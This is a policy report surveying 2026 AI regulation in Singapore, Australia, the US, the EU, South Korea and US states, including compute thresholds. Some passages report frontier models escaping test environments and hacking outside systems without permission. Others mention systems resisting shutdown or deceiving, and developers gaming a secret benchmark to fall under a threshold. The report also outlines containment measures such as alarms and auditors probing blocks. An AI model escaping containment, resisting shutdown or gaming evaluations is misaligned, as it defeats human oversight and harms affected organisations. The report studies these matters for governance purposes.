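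AI Verify, a testing toolkit that the government launched in 2022, lets companies check their AI systems against the principles. A company runs software tests on its own system, for example to see whether it treats groups of people differently or whether small changes to the input disrupt its results. The company also answers questions about its procedures, such as who supervises the system, and supplies evidence for its answers. The toolkit then produces a report the company can show to customers or investors. Schwab and colleagues note that AI Verify is one of very few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks that a company should test for. A separate starter kit from 2026 covers applications built on large language models, such as chatbots.

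The toolkit sets no pass mark, a weakness it shares with most of the provisions that call for safety tests across the twenty jurisdictions. The company decides whether to run the tests and what to do about a bad result. A buyer can still compare two suppliers that ran the same tests, which is probably the main reason for a company to use the toolkit. The toolkit gives the public less protection from a developer that has no need to impress such buyers.

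The 2024 framework contains plans for firmer measures. It proposes a basic set of safety tests that developers should have to run and, eventually, a scheme to accredit testers. It also recommends that companies notify the authorities of serious incidents, but doesn't define how serious an incident must be, so companies can't yet know which ones to report. The most definite promise in these documents is the government's own commitment, in its 2023 AI strategy, to test frontier models.

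Singapore does legislate where it sees a specific danger. Its data protection law applies to AI as to any other software, and a 2024 law bans deepfakes of candidates during elections. Schwab and colleagues found that three of the thirteen instruments dealing with general-purpose AI were binding.

### Australia

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and published a voluntary safety standard, as Public Spectrum reported. The two contained nearly the same ten measures, including risk management, testing and human oversight, so companies could practise under the standard before any law took effect. But in its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said in a statement from the Department of Industry,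 Science and Resources that the institute would "help identify future risks" so that the government could respond with suitable protections.

Existing Australian law includes privacy, consumer and online safety legislation. A binding online safety standard from 2024 deals with generative AI, but it applies to suppliers of internet services, not model developers. State governments have been stricter about their own use of AI. New South Wales requires its agencies to assess their AI systems and asks them whether a system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception.

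Australia's federal government changed direction in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI. Legislation is to follow in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The main concerns it reports are the energy use of data centres, payment for Australian artists and dependence on "foreign monopolies". In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, spoke of putting AI investments "on Australia's terms". Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department coordinates the design of the standards. The government planned to extend older laws to cover everyday uses of AI. The Attorney-General's Department listed a digital duty of care, privacy reform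 and possible changes to consumer law to address practices such as retailers' use of surveillance to set prices.

The Medicare incident made the plans for frontier developers much firmer. The incident happened in June, but the government commissioned a review only in September, after OpenAI had reported it. By October ministers were consulting on mandatory standards that included the safety of frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to let independent experts evaluate their models, keep their systems secure throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government rapidly. They would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety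 frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

The review made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government accepted them all. None of this is law yet, and ministers have already abandoned one set of mandatory rules, the 2024 guardrails, which would have covered a broad range of high-risk uses across the economy. The duties announced in November would apply to only a few frontier companies, which makes them easier to enforce and gives fewer Australian businesses a reason to object.

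Australia will also test the British argument that a country without a frontier developer risks losing access to models if it legislates alone. Australia has no such developer and a smaller economy than Britain. If it passes the law and the leading companies keep selling their models there, British ministers will find that argument harder to make. If they delay releases or withdraw, Reynolds will have the evidence he lacked in December.

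### The five countries compared

| Country | Main instrument | Binding law that still applies | Coordinator | What could lead to firmer action | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2023 white paper with five principles | Data protection, equality and financial law; Online Safety Act | Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Evidence that ministers consider sufficient | Possible incident reporting under a cyber security bill; no general testing duty |
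| Japan | AI Promotion Act 2025, without fines | Personal data, copyright and criminal law | AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister | Harm to people's rights, which leads to an investigation and advice | First national plan in place; testing rules for government suppliers |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines 2025 | Information technology, data protection and criminal law | Electronics and IT ministry; proposed AI Governance Group | Gaps in existing law | Binding rules for online platforms, none for model developers |
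| Singapore | Model frameworks and AI Verify | Data protection law; ban on election deepfakes | Infocomm Media Development Authority | A specific danger; the threshold for reporting incidents is undecided | Voluntary testing; accreditation of testers still a proposal |
| Australia | Guidance and existing law; national standards in preparation | Privacy, consumer and online safety law | Office of AI in the prime minister's department | The Medicare incident has already led to it | Government plans a frontier AI regulator with penalties |

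### Twenty middle powers

Most other countries without a frontier developer also rely on guidance and existing regulators. Schwab and colleagues call such countries AI "middle powers". The researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites in twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept only instruments that defined some kind of general-purpose AI or responded to a risk specific to it, such as help with making biological weapons. They then looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used an AI model to help extract about four-fifths of the records and checked each one against the original text. If a complete search found nothing in one of these four areas, they recorded that as a finding.

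A sample of 101 instruments covering twenty jurisdictions contains 382 provisions, 85 of them binding. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Britain, Japan, India, Singapore and Australia together account for 161 of the 382 provisions, or 42 per cent, so they are among the most active countries in the sample even though little of what they produce is binding.

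Weak enforcement is as common as weak legal form. Of the 181 provisions that only recommend something, 32 come from a body that has enforcement powers and expects firms to comply or explain why they have not. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 let organisations assess themselves and only 30 mention an independent assessor. Governments have also mostly given the work to existing institutions. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies that the instruments name existed before they had a role in AI.

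Some countries rely on guidance, or lack even that, partly because binding legislation has stalled and not because they judged that soft law works better. Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil have all drafted broad bills with strict duties for developers, but none has passed. Brazil's has been before the legislature for more than three years, and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. South Africa withdrew its draft policy in April 2026 and had nothing that met the researchers' test.

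South Korea is the clearest exception outside the EU. Its AI law requires both developers and companies that deploy AI to assess and manage risk. The paper is inconsistent about whether this includes evaluating models. Its summary says only the EU requires developers to evaluate models, but its detailed findings also list an article of the South Korean law.

The counts are an imperfect measure of how strictly a country governs AI. They leave out general laws that also apply to AI, such as data protection and equality law, and Britain relies mainly on these. The study is therefore a better guide to rules for developers, which older laws rarely cover, than to rules for hiring or lending. The researchers also took some of their categories from the EU AI Act, which they acknowledge partly explains why the EU's rules appear so complete.

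The study's search ended in July, so it does not include Australia's plans for frontier developers. If Australia enacts them before any of the stalled bills becomes law, it will be the third of the twenty jurisdictions, after the EU and South Korea, with economy-wide binding rules for developers of general-purpose models.

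## How does the US federal government combine voluntary agreements with compulsion?

The leading frontier developers are American, so the US government has far more leverage over them than Britain or Australia does. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, and President Donald Trump opposes one. In 2026 his administration relied mainly on voluntary agreements with the companies. But in June the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

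### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing a broader version he had planned to sign on 21 May. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

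The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructs federal agencies and places no duties on developers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to set up a testing scheme by developing a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and choosing the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the order does not define that term. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme unless it was also good at hacking.

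A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The partners get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities. Defenders can then find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers have the same tool.

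The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to its partners on 1 March and to the public on 22 March. The government could have access from 30 January, 51 days before the public. The developer may not lose all of that time, because it can run its own tests during the same weeks.

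The order does not name the agency that examines a model during the 30 days. The Commerce Department only advises on the scheme's design, through its standards agency, which houses CAISI, the American AI safety institute. According to BGR, even this role was added to the May draft.

The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what agencies can do under that section, and a later clause preserves every power that departments already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government. If officials asked to keep a model for 40 days, the developer could refuse, but it could not sue them for breaking the order.

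### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and the department often applies them to advanced chips. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

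The action against Anthropic was not part of the order's testing scheme, because officials did not finish designing that scheme until August. The government could therefore stop a release whether or not the developer had agreed to testing. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence of compulsion, because it involved a request rather than an order and the company may have had its own reasons for a gradual release. But any developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best models for 19 days has good reason to agree to the next request.

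The earlier model of compliance shows roughly how strong that reason is. Suppose again that cooperation costs a developer $20 million, that refusing costs it $5 million in reputation, and that its model earns $10 million in profit a day. A 19-day withdrawal would cost it $190 million. The developer will cooperate if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a withdrawal by at least about 8 percentage points, because the expected loss (0.08 × $190 million) would roughly equal the $15 million it saves by refusing. Using the power once may be enough to change how every developer behaves.

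The United States has no ordinary licensing system for AI models, because an American developer can legally release one without permission. In an ordinary licensing system, such as the one for medicines, a company may not sell a product until it has permission, and the law identifies who must apply, which tests they must pass and how they can appeal. But Conner is right about the practical effect, because a developer that fears an export control will probably ask officials before it releases a powerful model and treat their answer as a decision.

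Calling the arrangement "licensing" also makes it sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for a licence can usually read the conditions and challenge a refusal. Here, the test is classified and officials can turn to a power designed for another purpose. Officials have used that power in only one known case of this kind, so developers have little evidence to predict when it will be used again.

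### An unpublished testing framework

CBS News reported that the administration finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Conner lists open questions, including which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

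The benchmark should be kept secret because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But the order calls for only the benchmark to be classified. Officials could publish the rest, such as how a developer applies, who gets access to its model and what happens if the developer disagrees with the NSA, without revealing the test questions.

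Secrecy also harms developers. A company outside the small group that deals regularly with the White House may not know whether the scheme applies to its next model. Nobody outside the government can check whether officials treat rivals alike, which matters because the administration has political favourites and opponents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, a report for the news site Axios, calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman" (Basu, 2026). There is no evidence that politics caused the action against Anthropic in June, but the government can't easily disprove it without published criteria.

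The framework could also cause problems for US allies. British ministers oppose a testing law partly because American companies already give their AI Security Institute early access to models. If the framework restricts what developers can share with foreign governments, Britain could lose that access however accommodating it is towards the companies. The delays that MPs complained of in July came before the framework was final, so the framework can't have been the only cause.

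### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The administration's next agreement dealt with safety inside the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases of models getting beyond their test environments, some of which had entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a short safety accord at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

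Five chief executives signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that the models don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these groups and make sure the company acts on them.

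For example, to prevent a model from escaping its test environment, engineers might block its internet access and set an alarm in case it gets through. The internal team would check that the alarm works, and the auditor might try to get past the block without setting it off. If the auditor succeeded, the board committee would have to make sure the engineers fixed the flaw. The arrangement depends on people reporting bad news and executives acting on it, which they don't always do. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

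Trump called the accord "morally binding" because it has no legal force. The administration announced no means of enforcing it, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball quotes his explanation that AI models are "very complex" and that it is hard for outsiders to "get into" them. This is an odd defence of an accord that relies on external auditors to examine the models. The NSA's benchmark also assumes that outsiders can test a model.

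Trump added that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who use AI for harm. Executive Order 14409 also directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes such as AI-assisted hacking. But criminal hacking law mainly covers people who intend to break in, and the incidents behind the accord involved models that did things their developers had not intended. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers and is therefore the agency most likely to bring a legal case over a broken public promise.

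A company that breaks a morally binding promise risks its reputation and the president's goodwill. That goodwill may matter more than it sounds, because the federal government is a large customer for many developers and had already shown in June that it could take a model off the market. Trump has not threatened to use export controls against a company that breaks the accord, but executives have presumably considered that he might.

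The government's language became firmer in October, when the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, began work. The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and they agreed on dates for the accord's commitments.

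| Layer of the accord | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum standards will be |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | How much authority it will have |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
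| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether the meeting will happen on time |

The accord is easier to check than most pledges because it sets dates, including a New Year deadline for hiring an auditor. Meeting those dates is much weaker evidence of safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to complete their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any auditor had found a fault, let alone made the company fix it. The commitment to board reviews is the weakest, since the companies agree only that they "will aim to" hold them by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

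### What should come next

According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, though the companies committed to them regardless. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports.

Trump continues to oppose legislation, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Cooperation has brought some results. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and told the government before the public. Neither the order nor the accord required this. But companies have little to lose by sharing such a discovery,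 and they may be slower to report a fault in their own safeguards.

Congress is in no hurry either. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Obsolescence is more of a problem for technical details than for a lasting duty such as outside testing.

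Amodei set out a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people had time to study it.

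Such a law would go well beyond the accord, under which companies hire their own auditors and no official can stop a training run. It would also let the government intervene earlier than it did in June, when it acted against finished models. The law might still give developers some protection, since Congress could specify what evidence officials need before they intervene and how long a block can last, and could give companies a right of appeal. Developers have none of these assurances under the unpublished framework.

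According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The danger is real because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If evaluators and audits cost $30 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $100 million would spend 30 per cent. A law can avoid most of this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California does with its heaviest duties.

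The voluntary approach is also open to the charge of capture. If capture means that companies influence the rules that apply to them, it has already happened without a statute. Six large companies signed the accord and agreed to meet regularly to set industry standards. Technology leaders also reportedly persuaded Trump to postpone his order in May, and the version he signed gave the government a third as much time with new models as the postponed version would have.

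Londono (2026) makes a more considered case for the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues instead that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the American public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. Pascal has the better argument on extreme risks, where mistakes are hard to correct afterwards.

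Opponents of state regulation have tried to override, or pre-empt, the states' AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither an executive order nor a voluntary accord can repeal a state law, so the states have kept legislating. Duball notes that their efforts mostly concern narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions, though California, New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier developers.

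Supporters of pre-emption usually argue that one national rule is easier to follow than fifty different ones, which is reasonable if Congress supplies that rule. If Congress overrode the three state frontier laws without replacing them, developers would lose published duties and fines and be left with a morally binding promise, a secret testing framework and occasional export controls. The state laws therefore give supporters of federal regulation bargaining power, because a company that wants a single national rule needs Congress to pass one.

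## Which extreme risks have binding rules, and where is the line drawn?

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea have binding rules for developers of very large AI models. The rules apply whether or not a model has hurt anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York then replaced much of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with similar wording (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Its House of Representatives had passed the bill 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), so such rules can win support from both parties.

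| Law | Risk covered | Thresholds | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 10^26 training operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
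| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
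| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Large-scale harm from the most advanced models, including harm to health, security and fundamental rights | Presumed above 10^25 training operations; the European Commission can add other models; no revenue threshold | Test models; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft and attack | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
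| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Risks across the system's life cycle, with no figure for deaths or damage | At least 10^26 training operations; no revenue threshold for this duty | Identify, assess and reduce risks; monitor and respond to incidents; send the results to the science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order to correct a violation | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |

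SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws that developers had to comply with by December 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register from January 2027 and publish a framework a year later.

### How large a disaster counts

The three states define catastrophic risk in almost identical words and with the same exclusions. A model does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating information that anyone could read in a textbook, even if that information is dangerous. The definitions also exclude lawful activities of the federal government, including military uses of a model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

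The harm must also come from a single incident. If criminals used one model in thirty unrelated attacks that each killed ten people, 300 people would die, but no single attack would pass the threshold of 50. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found that neither law provides a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report.

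The EU defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The definition includes foreseeable harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", and it sets no minimum number of deaths. If thousands of employers used hiring tools that shared a hidden bias from the same model, the EU could plausibly treat that as a systemic risk, but the American states could not treat it as a catastrophic one. The EU's broader definition is harder to apply, because developers can count deaths more easily than they can judge when an effect on society has become significant.

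### A safety framework with legal force

The state laws all require developers to keep promises they write themselves. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including how the company decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, how it reduces the danger, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use, since a model can evade its developer's control even if it is never sold.

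Besides the framework, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties if the developer fails to publish a required document, departs from its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance.

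For example, a developer might promise in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. If it releases a model without the test, it has broken the framework and could owe up to $1 million. If it also announces that the biologists approved the model, it has made a false statement. A court that counted these as two violations could impose up to $2 million in California, or $4 million in New York or Illinois, where the maximum rises after the first violation.

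Smaller frontier developers have the same lighter duties in New York and Illinois as in California, except that they must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A hospital that buys access to a frontier model therefore has no duties under the act.

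New York has given its regulator more room to strengthen the rules later. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that can make regulations and consider new reporting requirements. Large developers must register to operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, so the office will need more than that fine if a large company refuses to register.

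A developer can satisfy the whole Illinois Act by meeting a federal standard that the state has recognised, if that standard has equivalent requirements for audits and incident reports. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reports. The White House accord of September 2026 would probably not qualify in any of the three states, because they recognise only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents.

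### What the developer decides

None of the three state laws sets an acceptable level of risk or requires developers to set a numerical one. To use invented figures, one developer might withhold a model if it estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at more than 1 in 100,000, while a rival accepts up to 1 in 1,000. Both could publish and follow their frameworks and comply fully with the law, though the rival accepts a hundred times as much risk.

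The developer also chooses its tests, its safeguards and the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need them. It must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but California and New York do not require it to hire any. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has met the requirements, including the duty to follow its framework, but they cannot reject a framework for allowing too much risk. No official can use these laws to block a model's release.

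A developer that makes precise, demanding promises is also easier to sue than one that makes vague ones. If a framework says that the company will "take appropriate measures" before release, an attorney general will struggle to prove a breach. RAISE partly addresses this by requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The same passage in SB 53 and SB 315 omits those words. The ban on misleading statements also helps, but it may not cover a statement that is vague but true.

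The 30-day deadline for publishing changes to a framework also leaves a gap, because none of the laws requires developers to publish a change before it takes effect. A company could apparently drop a test from its framework on 1 March, release a model without the test on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. Its report on the model would have to appear by 2 March and describe the steps taken under the framework, so a careful reader might notice the missing test, but the model would already be on sale by then.

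Supporters think this freedom is justified while governments know less than developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy. Companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and officials check what they claim. The American Enterprise Institute likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. These are good reasons not to write a list of required tests into a statute, but weaker reasons to let developers set the acceptable level of risk, because deciding how much danger the public should face doesn't require knowing how to train a model.

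The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to American securities law, which requires companies that sell shares to disclose their risks truthfully but does not have officials decide whether the shares are a good purchase. The comparison explains the method well, but investors who read about a risk can decline to invest, whereas people who read that a developer accepts a high risk of an epidemic cannot opt out of that risk. Disclosure protects them only if customers, journalists, employees or legislators put pressure on the company.

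### Duties in Europe and South Korea

The EU gives more of the decision to its regulator. A developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risk and test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces these duties from the consolidated Act of July 2026. The developer can rely on an approved code of practice to show compliance. If it prefers its own approach, it must convince the European Commission that the approach is adequate, so a company could fully follow its own framework and still break the Act.

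The Act does not specify an acceptable level of risk either, but it lets the Commission judge whether a developer has done enough. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

Fines in the EU are much larger than in California. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue could owe $900 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. In the earlier model of compliance, where testing cost $20 million and a broken promise cost $5 million in reputation, this developer would comply if it expected even a 2 per cent chance of the maximum fine.

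South Korea's law resembles the EU's in form, but its financial consequences are closer to those of a pledge. Developers must manage risks and report the results to the science ministry, which can order them to correct violations. A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of about $20,000, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in within half a minute. The order could still matter to a company that sells to the Korean government or needs its goodwill, as ministry guidance does in Japan.

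### Estimating training compute

All five laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, to decide which developers to cover. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model learns from. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

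A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

This amount of compute is above the EU's line of 10^25 operations and below the line of 10^26 in California's SB 53. The developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations under SB 53. To cross California's line, it would have to train a model with more than 1.1 trillion parameters on the same data, or train the 200-billion-parameter model on more than 83 trillion tokens.

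The Commission's guidelines include an example that matches the formula. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 operations, about one-240th of the total in the example above.

Developers can also estimate compute from the chips they used, as BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes. In another example from the guidelines, a model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100 and used 6.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. At that speed, 10,000 chips would train the 200-billion-parameter model in about 43 days.

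The states also count the compute used in later training. Developers now often improve a trained model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. If the developer in the example used five times the original compute on this stage, it would add 9 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.08 × 10^26. The same 200-billion-parameter model would then become a frontier model under California's law.

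### Why legislators use compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so it knows in advance which rules will apply. In the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, according to the text of Article 52 in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. This notice can be due well before the model exists. Early notice is useful because some dangers, such as theft of the model or its escape from the developer's control, can arise before release.

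SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must favour simple definitions that companies can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds meet these three criteria fairly well. Schwab and colleagues, for example, used published outside estimates to conclude that the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere had not crossed California's threshold by July 2026.

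Compute is also a reasonable guide to capability when developers use similar methods, because models trained with much more of it have usually been able to do more. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Legislators can therefore regulate the most likely sources of extreme risk without first agreeing on how to measure that risk.

### Efficient models below the line

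The threshold measures training compute, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year (an invented rate). A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 is above California's threshold. An equally capable model would take 8 × 10^25 operations in 2027, which is below it. By 2030 such a model would take only 10^25 operations, and even the EU would no longer presume that it has systemic risk.

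Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the 200-billion-parameter model used 20 billion at a time, training it on the same data would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, below every line in the table. It would probably be less capable than the original, but by much less than one would expect from a tenfold drop in compute. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, to give it some of the large model's abilities with little compute.

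The leading companies will probably stay above the thresholds, since they use part of every efficiency gain to build more capable models. The problem is the developers a year or two behind them, some of which release models that anyone can download and modify. California's legislators anticipated this and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

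The state laws cover only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so they also miss dangerous models that are specialised. A model that designs proteins or viruses could fall outside the laws however much compute was used to train it, though it might be more useful than a chatbot to someone making a biological weapon.

The EU can adjust its threshold most easily. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, which it can do without a new Act. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. In the three states, officials can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to pass it. New York's first report with recommendations is not due until 2028, and Illinois's is not due until 2029.

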